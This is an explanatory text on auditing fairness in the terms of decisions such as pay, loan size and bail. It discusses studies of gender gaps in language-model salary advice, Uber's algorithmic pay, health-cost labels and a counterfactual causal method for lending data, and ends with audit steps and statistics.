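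Experiments on human employers also leave out pay and other terms. Researchers send out matching applications under different names and count the replies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. These experiments end before anyone offers a salary, because an invented applicant cannot attend an interview. Researchers can, however, ask a language model to propose a salary for an invented applicant.

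Job title and pay are hard to separate. Suppose an employer hires women as analysts and equally qualified men as senior analysts. An auditor who compared pay only within each title would find no gap. Similarly, an auditor who compared prime borrowers only with other prime borrowers would miss steering into subprime loans.

### Hired more often, offered less

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) provides the clearest example of a hiring gap and a pay gap in opposite directions. In separate questions, the researchers asked language models to rate each candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire the candidate, and say what total annual compensation to offer.

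The researchers used 120 real, anonymous résumés, five from each of 24 fields, and changed only the name or the pronouns. One set of tests used 25 common female names and 25 common male ones. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

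Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated women as more qualified. Yet five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less pay on average.

An auditor who looked only at hiring would calculate an adverse impact ratio of about 0.87 for men, which passes the four-fifths rule. She would conclude that the models, if anything, favour women. If an employer then adjusted the software to hire both sexes equally often, women would lose their hiring advantage and still get lower offers.

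However, the pay gap across all fields is small, at under 3 cents on the dollar, or less than $2,400 a year on an $80,000 salary. The largest gap, 89 cents offered to women for each dollar offered to men, comes from one model (Mistral) in one field (consulting), with pronouns and an instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Each field had only five résumés, and with 24 fields, seven models and several prompts, a few combinations would probably show large gaps by chance.

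The two gaps also did not always occur in the same model. With gendered names and the plain questions, no model showed a statistically significant difference between women and men in both hiring and pay. When the researchers also asked for reasons, three models showed significant differences in both. The opposite signs of the hiring and pay gaps are therefore better evidence about these models as a group than about any one of them.

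The hiring and pay questions were separate. The pay question presented each applicant as someone the model was already excited to hire, so every résumé received a salary, even if the model would have rejected it when asked about hiring. This avoids selection at approval, so the lower offers to women cannot have arisen because the models hired more women with weak résumés. But the test is less realistic, since an employer sets pay only for the people it has chosen.

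Gerszberg and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps in two ways, by asking the models to explain their answers and by telling them to treat candidates fairly. Neither worked reliably. Asking for an explanation also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the rest of the prompt.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. But it also cites contrary evidence, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered language in the job description.

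### Names, descriptions and job titles

Keita and colleagues ran a larger test of pay, though it was not entirely separate because they used the same public collection of résumés. They wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They gave every version to five models, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior human resources expert. The models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable job titles and wrote a short recommendation.

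In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. These gaps are close to the overall gap that Gerszberg and colleagues found. The researchers did not ask the models whether to hire the candidate, so their results cannot show whether these models also preferred women in hiring.

The researchers gave the male and female versions different names and pronouns, but also stereotypical descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of the names and pronouns from that of the descriptions, they swapped the descriptions between the sexes in a test with 300 of the résumés and four of the models.

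| What changed | Ordinary recruiter | Senior expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male name, title and pronouns, same description | Higher salary in 3 of 4 models | Higher salary in 1 of 4 models |
| Male-style description, same name, title and pronouns | Higher salary in 4 of 4 models | Higher salary in 4 of 4 models |

If real applicants describe themselves in these ways, an employer who hid their names from the software would remove only part of the pay gap. But a phrase such as "business leader", which the researchers used for some male versions, could also be a legitimate reason to expect a higher salary.

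The job titles gave weaker evidence of bias. For GPT-4o-mini, the top five suggestions for the male and female versions of a résumé had only two or three titles in common on average. But a model can give different lists even when it gets the same prompt twice, so an auditor has to measure that variation before attributing any of the difference to gender. When Keita and colleagues sorted the titles by type of work, they found only a small tilt towards management jobs for men.

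### What models tell candidates to ask for

Candidates also use language models, including for advice on what to negotiate. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested this advice with 86,000 queries. The results concern what models tell candidates, not employers' decisions, so a yes-or-no audit would have no approvals or denials to compare.

The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests from candidates who stated their gender and differed in age and occupation. On average, the model recommended salaries that were $2,408 higher for men. Women received 80% of its suggestions to negotiate for childcare support, while men received 61% of its suggestions about stock options or other equity.

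The second experiment used 80,000 queries, divided equally among Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the candidate's name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but would be roughly $2,500 without Claude. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the fact that all four models favored men than on the average gap.

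The models also suggested a wider salary range for men. Claude's range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. An auditor who compared only the target salary would miss this difference.

Each model then ranked 25 employment terms by how important each was to negotiate. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women than for men, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

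| Term | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

After correction for testing many terms, the models ranked 10 of the 25 terms significantly higher for women and 14 higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The rankings followed a familiar stereotype. The models generally ranked a term higher for women if 500 US adults associated it more with a caregiver than with a breadwinner.

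Born and colleagues accept that the models might be predicting what women and men want on average, but point out that the candidates had said nothing about their families or preferences. Asking for remote work may also be good advice, and a woman who gets remote work might be happier than a man who gets more equity. The problem is that neither candidate knows the model would have advised the other differently.

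The study did not test whether candidates follow the advice or whether employers agree to what they ask for. It also used only names that Americans typically associate with white people. If candidates follow the advice, an employer auditing its own offers might find that women earned less because they asked for less, without learning that software had suggested the lower figure.

### Knowledge questions and salary advice

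A model can look fair on one task and biased on another. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks using Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

In the first, they told the model to take on an identity, such as "female" or "Hispanic", and gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. They used 100 questions in each of 18 subjects and compared the scores of different identities. Only 5 of the 720 comparisons were statistically significant, and only 2 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about 36.

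In the second task, the user stated their sex, answered a question and asked the model whether the answer was correct. This produced more significant differences, and in all of them the models accepted women's answers more often than men's. Some models did so even when the answers were wrong. The yes-or-no judgements in Gerszberg and colleagues' hiring questions also favoured women.

In the third task, the user asked what salary to request as an opening offer for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver. The researchers repeated each request 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 (27.8%) showed significant differences. The researchers report that the suggested salaries were substantially lower for women than for men in some cases, and that they were also lower for people of colour and refugees. When they combined the traits with the highest average salaries and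 those with the lowest, a "male Asian expatriate" was advised to request significantly more than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

Only 40 of the 400 comparisons behind the 27.8% figure were between women and men. The others compared ethnic groups or types of migrant, so the figure does not measure bias against women. The 35 out of 40 result is an extreme case by design, because the researchers chose the two identities after seeing which traits got the highest and lowest salaries.

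The knowledge and salary results are not strictly comparable either. The first task assigned the identity to the model, while the third assigned it to the user. The knowledge questions also had correct answers, whereas a model can suggest many plausible salaries, so identity has more room to affect the figure. Sorokovikova and colleagues reasonably argue that pay is a more revealing test than knowledge. An employer who wants to know whether a model treats candidates fairly should test it on pay, because good results on a knowledge test provide little reassurance.

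### Pay by algorithm at Uber

All of these tests used invented requests, but work platforms provide records of real pay set by an algorithm. The audit in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covered only drivers Uber had already accepted, so a yes-or-no label would have been the same for all of them.

The researchers got the data without Uber's cooperation. People in the UK have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers used this right with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit. Their combined records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

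Uber originally based fares on distance and time and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The change in hourly pay over the following year depends on which hours count as work:

| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
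| All time available for work, including waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures adjust for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. A UK employment tribunal preferred the first definition of working time, and Uber prefers the second. Drivers spent more time waiting after the change, and Uber doesn't pay for that time. An auditor who used Uber's definition would therefore miss most of the fall in hourly pay.

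The mean also obscures changes in Uber's share of fares. The median share rose to 29%, although the mean stayed at 25%, which supports the company's claim that its cut was stable. Uber tended to keep a larger share of more expensive fares. It kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience. The drivers who earned more had accepted a somewhat higher share of the trips Uber offered them.

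The audit does not prove that dynamic pricing caused these changes, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. The drivers were volunteers, and people with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to take part. Only 4% were women, and the researchers did not compare pay by sex or race. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to audit pay than as evidence of unequal treatment between groups.

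Drivers also suspect that Uber personalises their pay. A collective claim covering about 241,000 drivers in the EU and UK reached a court in Amsterdam in September 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. Drivers say Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber denies that it adjusts offers to a driver's behaviour or history of accepting trips. To test this, an auditor would need the offers different drivers received for the same trip at the same time. Payment records would not be enough, since they leave out the offers drivers turned down.

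Individual pay rates may also be spreading beyond ride-hailing. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data to See How Low a Wage You'll Accept* (Sheera, 2026) cites a report from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, which found that US software vendors are selling similar systems to other sectors.

### One formula, different earnings

A pay formula can produce a gap between men and women even if it does not use sex as an input. *Pay Disparity Between Men and Women Even Exists in the Gig Economy* (Korosec, 2018) describes a study of more than 1.8 million US Uber drivers. Women earned 7% less per hour than men, although the algorithm did not use sex.

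The more recent *Women in the Platform Economy* (Adhvaryu, Adiputri and colleagues, 2026) used surveys and company records to study motorbike and scooter platforms. It found that women earned 6% to 8% less per hour than men in India, and 8% to 22% less in Indonesia. The gaps matched differences in when and where women worked and which services they provided. The researchers think that safety concerns and duties at home probably shaped these choices. If so, an auditor who compared only women and men working at the same times and places would miss much of the gap and some of the reasons for it.

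Platforms can also ration hours. Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company in the Glovo group, gave riders points for making more deliveries and for working evenings, weekends and holidays. Riders with more points had more choice of future shifts. ANSA (2023) reported in November that a court in Palermo had ruled that the system discriminated against many workers, including disabled and older riders. Foodinho had accepted all of these riders, but those who could not work at peak times had less choice of shifts.

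## How terms alter later outcomes and risk scores

Terms can affect what happens to a person later. A higher interest rate means larger monthly payments, so some borrowers who could have repaid a cheaper loan will default. The lender records the default and later trains a risk model on its records, with default as the label (the result the model learns to predict). If a lender charged one group more in the past, the extra defaults will lead later models to give the group's members higher risk scores, which will seem to justify higher rates. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024), in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, warn that this could become a never-ending loop.

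Suppose borrowers in two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same finances. In both places, 10% of borrowers with cheap loans default, compared with 20% of those with expensive loans. The lender gives expensive loans to most borrowers in South but to few in North.

| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap loans | 90% | 40% |
| Expensive loans | 10% | 60% |
| Borrowers who default | 11% | 16% |

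A model trained on these records would put the risk at 11% in North and 16% in South, although people in both places are equally able to repay. Leaving the interest rate out of the model does not help, because the rate has already affected who defaulted. The lender could leave out the neighbourhood too, but other inputs may reveal it.

Keeping the rate in the model does not solve the problem either. The model might correctly estimate the risk at 10% for cheap loans and 20% for expensive ones, but the lender still has to choose which rate to enter for each person. If the lender enters the rates people paid before, the average scores are again 11% and 16%.

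A default also stays on the borrower's credit record, where the next lender will use it to predict risk. The record doesn't show that an expensive loan helped cause the default.

The loop is stronger when terms have more effect on outcomes. In their mortgage study, Fuster and colleagues had to account for the effect of interest rates on default. The loop may be weaker for bail, since Griffin and colleagues estimated that nearly all arrested people in Dane County would behave the same way on a signature bond as on cash bail.

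### When the label is an amount of care

A label is contaminated if past terms helped determine it. In the most famous example, the label was one of the terms. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

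Costs measure the care a patient gets, not the care she needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores, even though the software did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who compared the predictions with the label would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same costs. Equalised odds has the same weakness because it compares decisions with recorded outcomes and assumes those outcomes are correct.

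The researchers worked with the software's maker on a new label that combined costs with a measure of health, which reduced the bias by 84%. A lender cannot fix its records this way, because the defaults did happen and there is no better measure of repayment to replace them. To remove the influence of past terms, the lender has to estimate who would have repaid on different terms.

### A causal graph with terms in it

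Majumdar and colleagues make this estimate with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first may affect the second. Their graph has four variables: the sensitive attribute *S*, the covariates *X*, the terms *Z* and the outcome *Y*. It covers only people the decision-maker approved.

| Arrow | Example in lending |
| --- | --- |
| *S* → *X* | Sex affects income and savings |
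| *S* → *Z* | The lender offers women and men with the same finances different terms |
| *X* → *Z* | The lender bases terms on income and savings |
| *X* → *Y* | Income and savings affect repayment |
| *Z* → *Y* | Terms affect repayment |
| *S* → *Y* | Sex affects the outcome in some other way, which is more plausible in health care |

Sex can therefore affect terms directly (*S* → *Z*) or through covariates (*S* → *X* → *Z*). Each variable also depends on a private factor, *U*, which stands for everything else that affects it:

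*X* = *f*(*S*, *U*<sub>X</sub>)

*Z* = *g*(*S*, *X*, *U*<sub>Z</sub>)

*Y* = *h*(*S*, *X*, *Z*, *U*<sub>Y</sub>)

Counterfactual terms are the terms a model estimates that a person would have received as a member of another group. The framework has two versions of them. Write *S*′ for the other sex. The total version changes the person's sex and lets her covariates change as a result, while the direct version keeps her covariates as they are:

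*Z*<sub>total</sub> = *g*(*S*′, *f*(*S*′, *U*<sub>X</sub>), *U*<sub>Z</sub>)

*Z*<sub>direct</sub> = *g*(*S*′, *X*, *U*<sub>Z</sub>)

The total treatment disparity is the average of *Z*<sub>total</sub> − *Z*, and the direct treatment disparity is the average of *Z*<sub>direct</sub> − *Z*. Majumdar and colleagues calculate both separately for women and men. If women's total disparity in loan size is +$5,000, the women would have received an estimated $5,000 more on average as men.

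Each disparity also has an effect on outcomes, which is the share of people whose outcome would change if they received the counterfactual terms:

total effect = P(*h*(*S*, *X*, *Z*<sub>total</sub>, *U*<sub>Y</sub>) ≠ *Y*)

direct effect = P(*h*(*S*, *X*, *Z*<sub>direct</sub>, *U*<sub>Y</sub>) ≠ *Y*)

In these formulas, the person's sex and covariates stay the same and only the terms change. The researchers report the effects separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted.

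### One applicant in three steps

Suppose income is 50 + 8*S* + *U*<sub>X</sub> and the loan is 0.4 × income + 2*S* + *U*<sub>Z</sub>, both in thousands of dollars, where *S* is 0 for women and 1 for men. Ana earns $46,000 and borrowed $20,000.

1. Abduction works out her private factors. Her income is $4,000 below the formula's figure for women, so *U*<sub>X</sub> is −4. The formula gives a loan of $18,400 on her income, so *U*<sub>Z</sub> is +1.6.
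2. Action changes *S* from 0 to 1 and leaves the private factors alone.
3. Prediction runs the formulas again. Her income becomes $54,000 and her loan becomes $25,200.

Ana's total disparity is therefore $5,200. For the direct disparity, the prediction step uses her real income of $46,000, which gives a loan of $22,000 and a disparity of $2,000. The remaining $3,200 is due to the difference in income.

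Ana's repayment is harder to predict, because a yes-or-no outcome gives little information about the private factor behind it. Suppose *U*<sub>Y</sub> is a measure of luck that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and someone with Ana's income defaults if it is below half the loan amount in thousands of dollars. Ana repaid $20,000, so her luck was at least 10. She would have defaulted on $25,200 if her luck was below 12.6, and the chance of that is 2.6 out of 90, or about 3%.

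The total effect combines Ana's real income of $46,000 with a loan the lender would have given her on an income of $54,000. It therefore partly measures what happens when people get loans sized for a different income. Men keep their higher incomes but get loans sized for lower ones. Some of them would very likely find these loans easier to repay.

Real lenders do not publish formulas like Ana's, so Majumdar and colleagues estimate them with a causal normalizing flow. This neural network converts a person's record into private factors and can convert those factors back into a record. The researchers specify that sex comes before covariates, covariates before terms, and terms before the outcome, but they do not have to specify how the covariates affect each other. To get the direct version, they restore the person's actual covariates before the network calculates the terms. Earlier methods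 for separating direct from indirect effects assumed linear relationships or used rougher approximations.

### Results in four lending datasets

In an interview with Cahalane, *Deborah D. Kanubala on Causal Fairness in Algorithmic Decisions*, Kanubala said the team reviewed many datasets but found only four suitable, because the others were incomplete or lacked important variables. According to the preprint, the four cover 166,637 mortgages from New York, 399,354 mortgages from Texas, 98,859 consumer loans from the company Home Credit, and 1,000 loans in the German Credit dataset.

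The table gives the median total disparity, which is the change in terms if the model treats each person as the other sex. "Approved by predictor" covers only loans that an equalised-odds predictor would also have granted.

| Term | Women, all loans | Women, approved by predictor | Men, all loans | Men, approved by predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, amount | +$30,000 | +$28,000 | −$30,000 | −$28,000 |
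| Texas, amount | +$19,000 | +$21,000 | −$20,000 | −$21,000 |
| Home Credit, amount (rupees) | +7,834 | +8,607 | −6,779 | −7,310 |
| Home Credit, regular payment (rupees) | +1,005 | +1,032 | −957 | −924 |
| German Credit, amount (marks) | +272 | +190 | −238 | −212 |
| German Credit, length (months) | +1.15 | +0.94 | −0.87 | −0.67 |

Choosing borrowers with an equalised-odds predictor hardly changes the gaps in the first three datasets, and in Texas it slightly widens them. The German Credit gap in loan size for women falls by about 30%.

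The direct disparities are less consistent. In the mortgage data, covariates account for most of the gap. In German Credit, the direct disparity for women is 133 marks, about half the total. In Home Credit, it changes sign. If women were treated as men, with covariates held fixed, the model would give them a loan 797 rupees smaller but a regular payment 708 rupees higher. The Majumdar and colleagues preprint reverses this result, describing women as getting smaller loans with higher payments. On these figures, men get the worse deal when finances are equal. The data contain neither interest rates nor loan lengths, so the higher payment could reflect a higher rate or a shorter loan.

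The next table shows how many outcomes would change if people got the other sex's terms. For mortgages, a good outcome means the applicant accepted the bank's offer. For the other two datasets, it means the borrower repaid.

| Dataset | Group | Bad outcomes that become good | Good outcomes that become bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Women | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| New York | Men | 3.9% | 0.2% |
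| Texas | Women | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Texas | Men | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Home Credit | Women | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| Home Credit | Men | 2.46% | 0.05% |
| German Credit | Women | 4.25% | 2.70% |
| German Credit | Men | 12.33% | 0.97% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude from the mortgage data that offering women larger loans would not reduce agreement. This is roughly right, but the two percentages in each row apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 approved women in New York accept their offers. With men's terms, about one of the 50 who declined would accept and about four of the 950 who accepted would decline, so agreement would fall by about 0.3 percentage points.

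The mortgage data do not show who repaid, so they cannot be used to tell whether the smaller loans to women prevented defaults. In the Home Credit and German Credit datasets, which do record repayment, the researchers find that repayment does not explain women's more cautious terms, and that the apparently generous terms given to men cause some of them to default. The researchers therefore describe men as potentially discriminated against.

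The Home Credit effects are very small. If 10% of the men default, giving men women's terms would prevent about two defaults per 1,000 men and cause less than one new default. The German Credit effects are larger but depend on a few people. The percentages match a test set of about 400 loans, in which, under women's terms, 9 of 73 men who defaulted would have repaid and 2 of about 207 who repaid would have defaulted. Among women, the percentages match two defaults prevented and two caused, so men's longer and larger loans would have caused no net increase in defaults. The preprint reported 8% instead of 12.33%, which also suggests that the estimate is unstable.

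Kanubala and colleagues had already studied German Credit with a simpler model that assumed linear relationships. They estimated that treating women as men would make their loans 20% larger and 10% longer and reduce their odds of repayment by 9%. Treating men as women would raise their odds of repayment by 10%. Both changes in odds reflect the same effect, because a linear model gives an equal and opposite result when the direction is reversed, and 1 divided by 0.91 is about 1.10. The effect is modest, since 10% better odds would raise a man's chance of repaying from 70% to 72%.

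Majumdar and colleagues cite the agreement between the two studies as support for their results, but both studies used the same 1,000 loans from the German Credit data. In *South German Credit Data*, Grömping (2019) found that the field for sex and marital status uses the same code for single men and for women who were not single. The field therefore cannot identify every borrower's sex, yet Majumdar and colleagues used it in their preprint to divide borrowers into women and men. German Credit can illustrate the method, but it is poor evidence about how the bank treated women.

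### Repairing the records

A lender that trains a new model on old records may reproduce the old terms. Majumdar and colleagues propose repairing the records before training. For the group that past terms harmed, they replace each person's terms with her counterfactual terms, and her outcome with the one a model predicts under those terms. They leave the other group's records unchanged.

The lender first has to decide which group the terms harmed. Majumdar and colleagues chose men as the harmed group in both Home Credit and German Credit, because men repaid slightly more often in the model when they got women's terms. The repair therefore gives everyone the terms a woman would get, which usually means a smaller loan.

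The researchers tested the repair with two measures, and a lower figure is better in both. For German Credit, the preprint defines them as

lender's loss = average of (1 − chance of repayment) × amount

borrower's interest = average of chance of repayment × amount × 10% × years.

The 10% is an assumption, because the data do not include each loan's interest rate. The results for men are:

| Dataset | Loss before | Loss after | Interest before | Interest after |
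| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home Credit (rupees) | 576,590 | 568,157 | 422,114 | 391,111 |
| German Credit (marks) | 1,164 | 940 | 496 | 394 |

In the German Credit dataset, the lender's loss falls by 19% and the interest by 21%. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fairer terms can benefit both sides. But both formulas multiply by the size of the loan, so both measures would have halved if the bank had halved every loan and the same people had repaid.

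Some of the improvement comes from better repayment. If 9 men switch from default to repayment and 2 switch the other way, defaults fall from 73 to 66, or by about 10%. If those loans were of average size, this would explain roughly half of the fall in the lender's loss. Smaller loans probably explain the rest. Smaller and shorter loans explain the whole fall in interest, because better repayment raises the interest figure in this formula.

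The measures also imply, absurdly, that the German lender and its borrowers would both have been better off without any loans. Before the repair, the lender lost 1,164 marks on the average man and earned 496 in interest. Lending nothing would have avoided that loss and cut the borrowers' interest to zero. Neither measure counts what a borrower can do with the money, so neither can show whether a larger loan is better.

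The AAAI version adds that models trained on the repaired records give better results for both sides and predict about as accurately as models trained on the original records. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers' own model produced some of the outcomes in the repaired records. To find out whether the repair works, a lender would have to offer the new terms to real borrowers and see who repaid.

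### Scoring everyone on the same terms

Majumdar and colleagues also propose a way to remove past terms from risk scores. Instead of estimating a person's risk on the terms she received, they average her risk over a fixed mix of terms, π, that is the same for everyone:

fair risk score = average over *z* from π of P(default if the terms were *z*).

In the earlier example, the lender could score people in both neighbourhoods using North's mix of 90% cheap loans and 10% expensive ones. The score would be 11% in both places. With South's mix, it would be 16% in both. Either mix gives the neighbourhoods equal scores, but the choice of mix determines how risky everyone appears.

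For Home Credit and German Credit, the researchers scored everyone as if they had received the terms women received. Men's risk scores fell, especially in German Credit. This narrowed the gap between men and women in Home Credit, where men's scores had been higher, but widened it in German Credit, where men's scores were already lower. The aim is to remove the part of the score that past terms caused, not to make the groups' average scores equal.

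Because the method bases its scores on one mix of terms, they do not predict what will happen on a particular loan. If the lender continues to give men larger loans, more of them will default than their fair scores indicate. A lender setting a price would still need to estimate the risk for the specific amount and rate on offer.

The method also samples loan terms without regard to the borrower's finances, so a low-income borrower's result partly reflects loans sized for much richer people. The researchers argue that the imagined loans are still realistic because women and men in these datasets received similar ranges of terms. This reduces the concern about differences between women and men, but it does not show that rich and poor borrowers received similar loans.

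The fair score also does not correct a borrower's credit history. If an expensive loan caused her to default five years ago, that default is now one of her covariates, and the method leaves it unchanged.

### Hidden factors

All of these estimates assume that there are no hidden confounders, which are factors missing from the data that affect two of the variables in the graph. For example, a loan officer might lend more to people with secure jobs, who are also more likely to repay. If the data do not include job security, larger loans will look safer than they are. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) observe in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* that this assumption rarely holds in the real world.

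Majumdar and colleagues reply that they designed the method for decision-makers. A bank knows every fact it used to set the terms, so it can include them all. Something the bank never knew could still affect both a borrower's income and her repayment, but they argue that this would distort only the direct measures, which hold covariates fixed.

This is a reasonable defence of a bank that uses the method on its own files, but not of the published results, because the researchers worked from public data, as an outside auditor would. The 2017 mortgage records, for instance, do not include credit scores, which lenders rely on heavily. The researchers accept in the preprint that an outsider may lack some of the covariates or terms.

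Selection at approval makes it harder even for the bank to estimate the effects of sex and loan terms, because the data cover only people with approved loans. If a bank approved women only when they seemed exceptionally reliable, the approved women would be more reliable than the approved men in ways the data might not show. That difference could then appear in the model as an effect of sex or of terms.

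Auditors can instead report a range rather than a single figure. Byun and colleagues show that an auditor can put meaningful limits on how often high-risk people receive a treatment, even with hidden confounders. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use a similar idea to estimate how being over 30 directly affected a defendant's chance of a high COMPAS risk score. The 95% interval ran from a decrease of 24 percentage points to an increase of 0.1, so the effect could be a large decrease or close to zero.

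The causal graph can also determine an audit's result before any effects are estimated. Rho and colleagues inferred a graph for COMPAS in which no path led from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race had to be zero. But they estimated that unmeasured causes linked to race made a high score 23 to 27 percentage points more likely for African-American defendants. They argue that an auditor should treat this difference as unfair too.

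Majumdar and colleagues also reply that a bank can test their estimates. The repair changes only the terms, which the bank controls, so the bank could try the new terms on a small group of borrowers. Such a trial is the best answer to most doubts about hidden factors, because if the bank chooses the borrowers at random, a factor such as job security cannot explain a difference in repayment.

But even a perfect trial could not confirm the effects on outcomes as the framework defines them. Suppose 80% of people repay with a large loan and 85% repay with a small one. This difference of 5 percentage points could arise because 5% of people would repay a small loan but not a large one, and nobody would do the reverse. It could also arise because 20% would repay only the small loan and 15% only the large one. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody takes both loans at once. Yan, Frauen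 and colleagues (2026) explain in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that a randomised trial can put limits on the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off but cannot determine it exactly.

The estimate that 12.33% of defaulting men in German Credit would have repaid is one such figure. It depends on the model's assumptions about each man's private factor, which are like the assumption about Ana's luck. An auditor could more safely report the change in the overall repayment rate, because that can be tested in a trial.

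### "Had she been a man"

The question of which loan a woman would have received as a man has no obvious meaning. Her sex may have affected her education, her career and whether she applied for a loan at all, and a man who differed in these ways would not clearly be the same applicant.

The direct version of the question is easier to understand. In Cahalane's interview, Kanubala asks what loan the applicant would have received if their gender had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Researchers can run an experiment close to this by sending a lender two applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender, as others have done with language models and job applications.

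No such experiment can test the total version, which also requires an estimate of how much a woman would have earned as a man. That estimate relies on her private factors staying the same through an entirely different life. The $30,000 gap in New York is a total disparity, so it is more speculative than the direct gap of about $7,000, even though it needs fewer assumptions about hidden confounders. The direct gap is more clearly defined but more vulnerable to missing data, such as credit scores.

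The step from terms to outcomes avoids this difficulty because it changes only the woman's loan, and the bank could have given her a different one.

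## How to measure group differences in terms

Majumdar and colleagues' method requires a model of how covariates, terms and outcomes affect one another. An auditor can find many gaps without such a model by comparing the terms that similar people in each group received.

### Five steps for an auditor

1. List every term the decision-maker controls. For a loan, these include the amount, interest rate, length, fees and any collateral.
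2. Record every offer, including those that applicants turned down, along with what each applicant asked for.
3. Choose a statistic for each term, the covariates to adjust for and the largest gap to tolerate.
4. Examine the terms together, because a better value on one can make up for a worse value on another.
5. Read the results beside an approval audit of the same applicants.

The requests in step 2 help explain gaps in amounts. If women ask for smaller loans than men, their offers will be smaller even if the lender grants every request in full. An auditor who has both the requested and offered amounts can compare the share of each request that the lender granted.

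*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes a protocol for auditing prices set by software. It requires the auditor to make all the choices in step 3 before looking at the data, so that she can't try several statistics and report the one she likes best. If she collects quotes for invented customers, she should request them all within a short period and record the version of the pricing model, because the company might update the model partway through.

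### A statistic for each kind of term

| Kind of term | Examples | Statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Loan size, interest rate, salary, hours of care | Standardised mean difference, regression |
| Amount with important extremes | Bail, delay in paying a claim | Comparison of whole distributions |
| Graded condition | Level of supervision before trial | Ordered model |
| Several options with no natural order | Type of medical treatment | Difference in assignment probabilities |

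The standardised mean difference puts gaps in dollars, months and percentages on one scale:

*d* = (average for Group A − average for Group B) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the term within the groups. Suppose the loans in the earlier example ($20,000 at 10% for Group A, $15,000 at 13% for Group B) are averages, with standard deviations of $10,000 and 2 percentage points. Then *d* is 0.5 for loan size and −1.5 for the interest rate, so the rate gap is three times as large relative to the usual variation. The auditor should report the gap in dollars as well, because *d* shrinks when a lender's terms vary more, even if the dollar gap stays the same.

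Regression gives the adjusted difference:

term = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × covariates + error.

Here *group* is 1 for members of Group B and 0 for members of Group A, so *b* is the gap between people with the same covariates. If the auditor uses the logarithm of the term instead, *b* gives the gap as a percentage.

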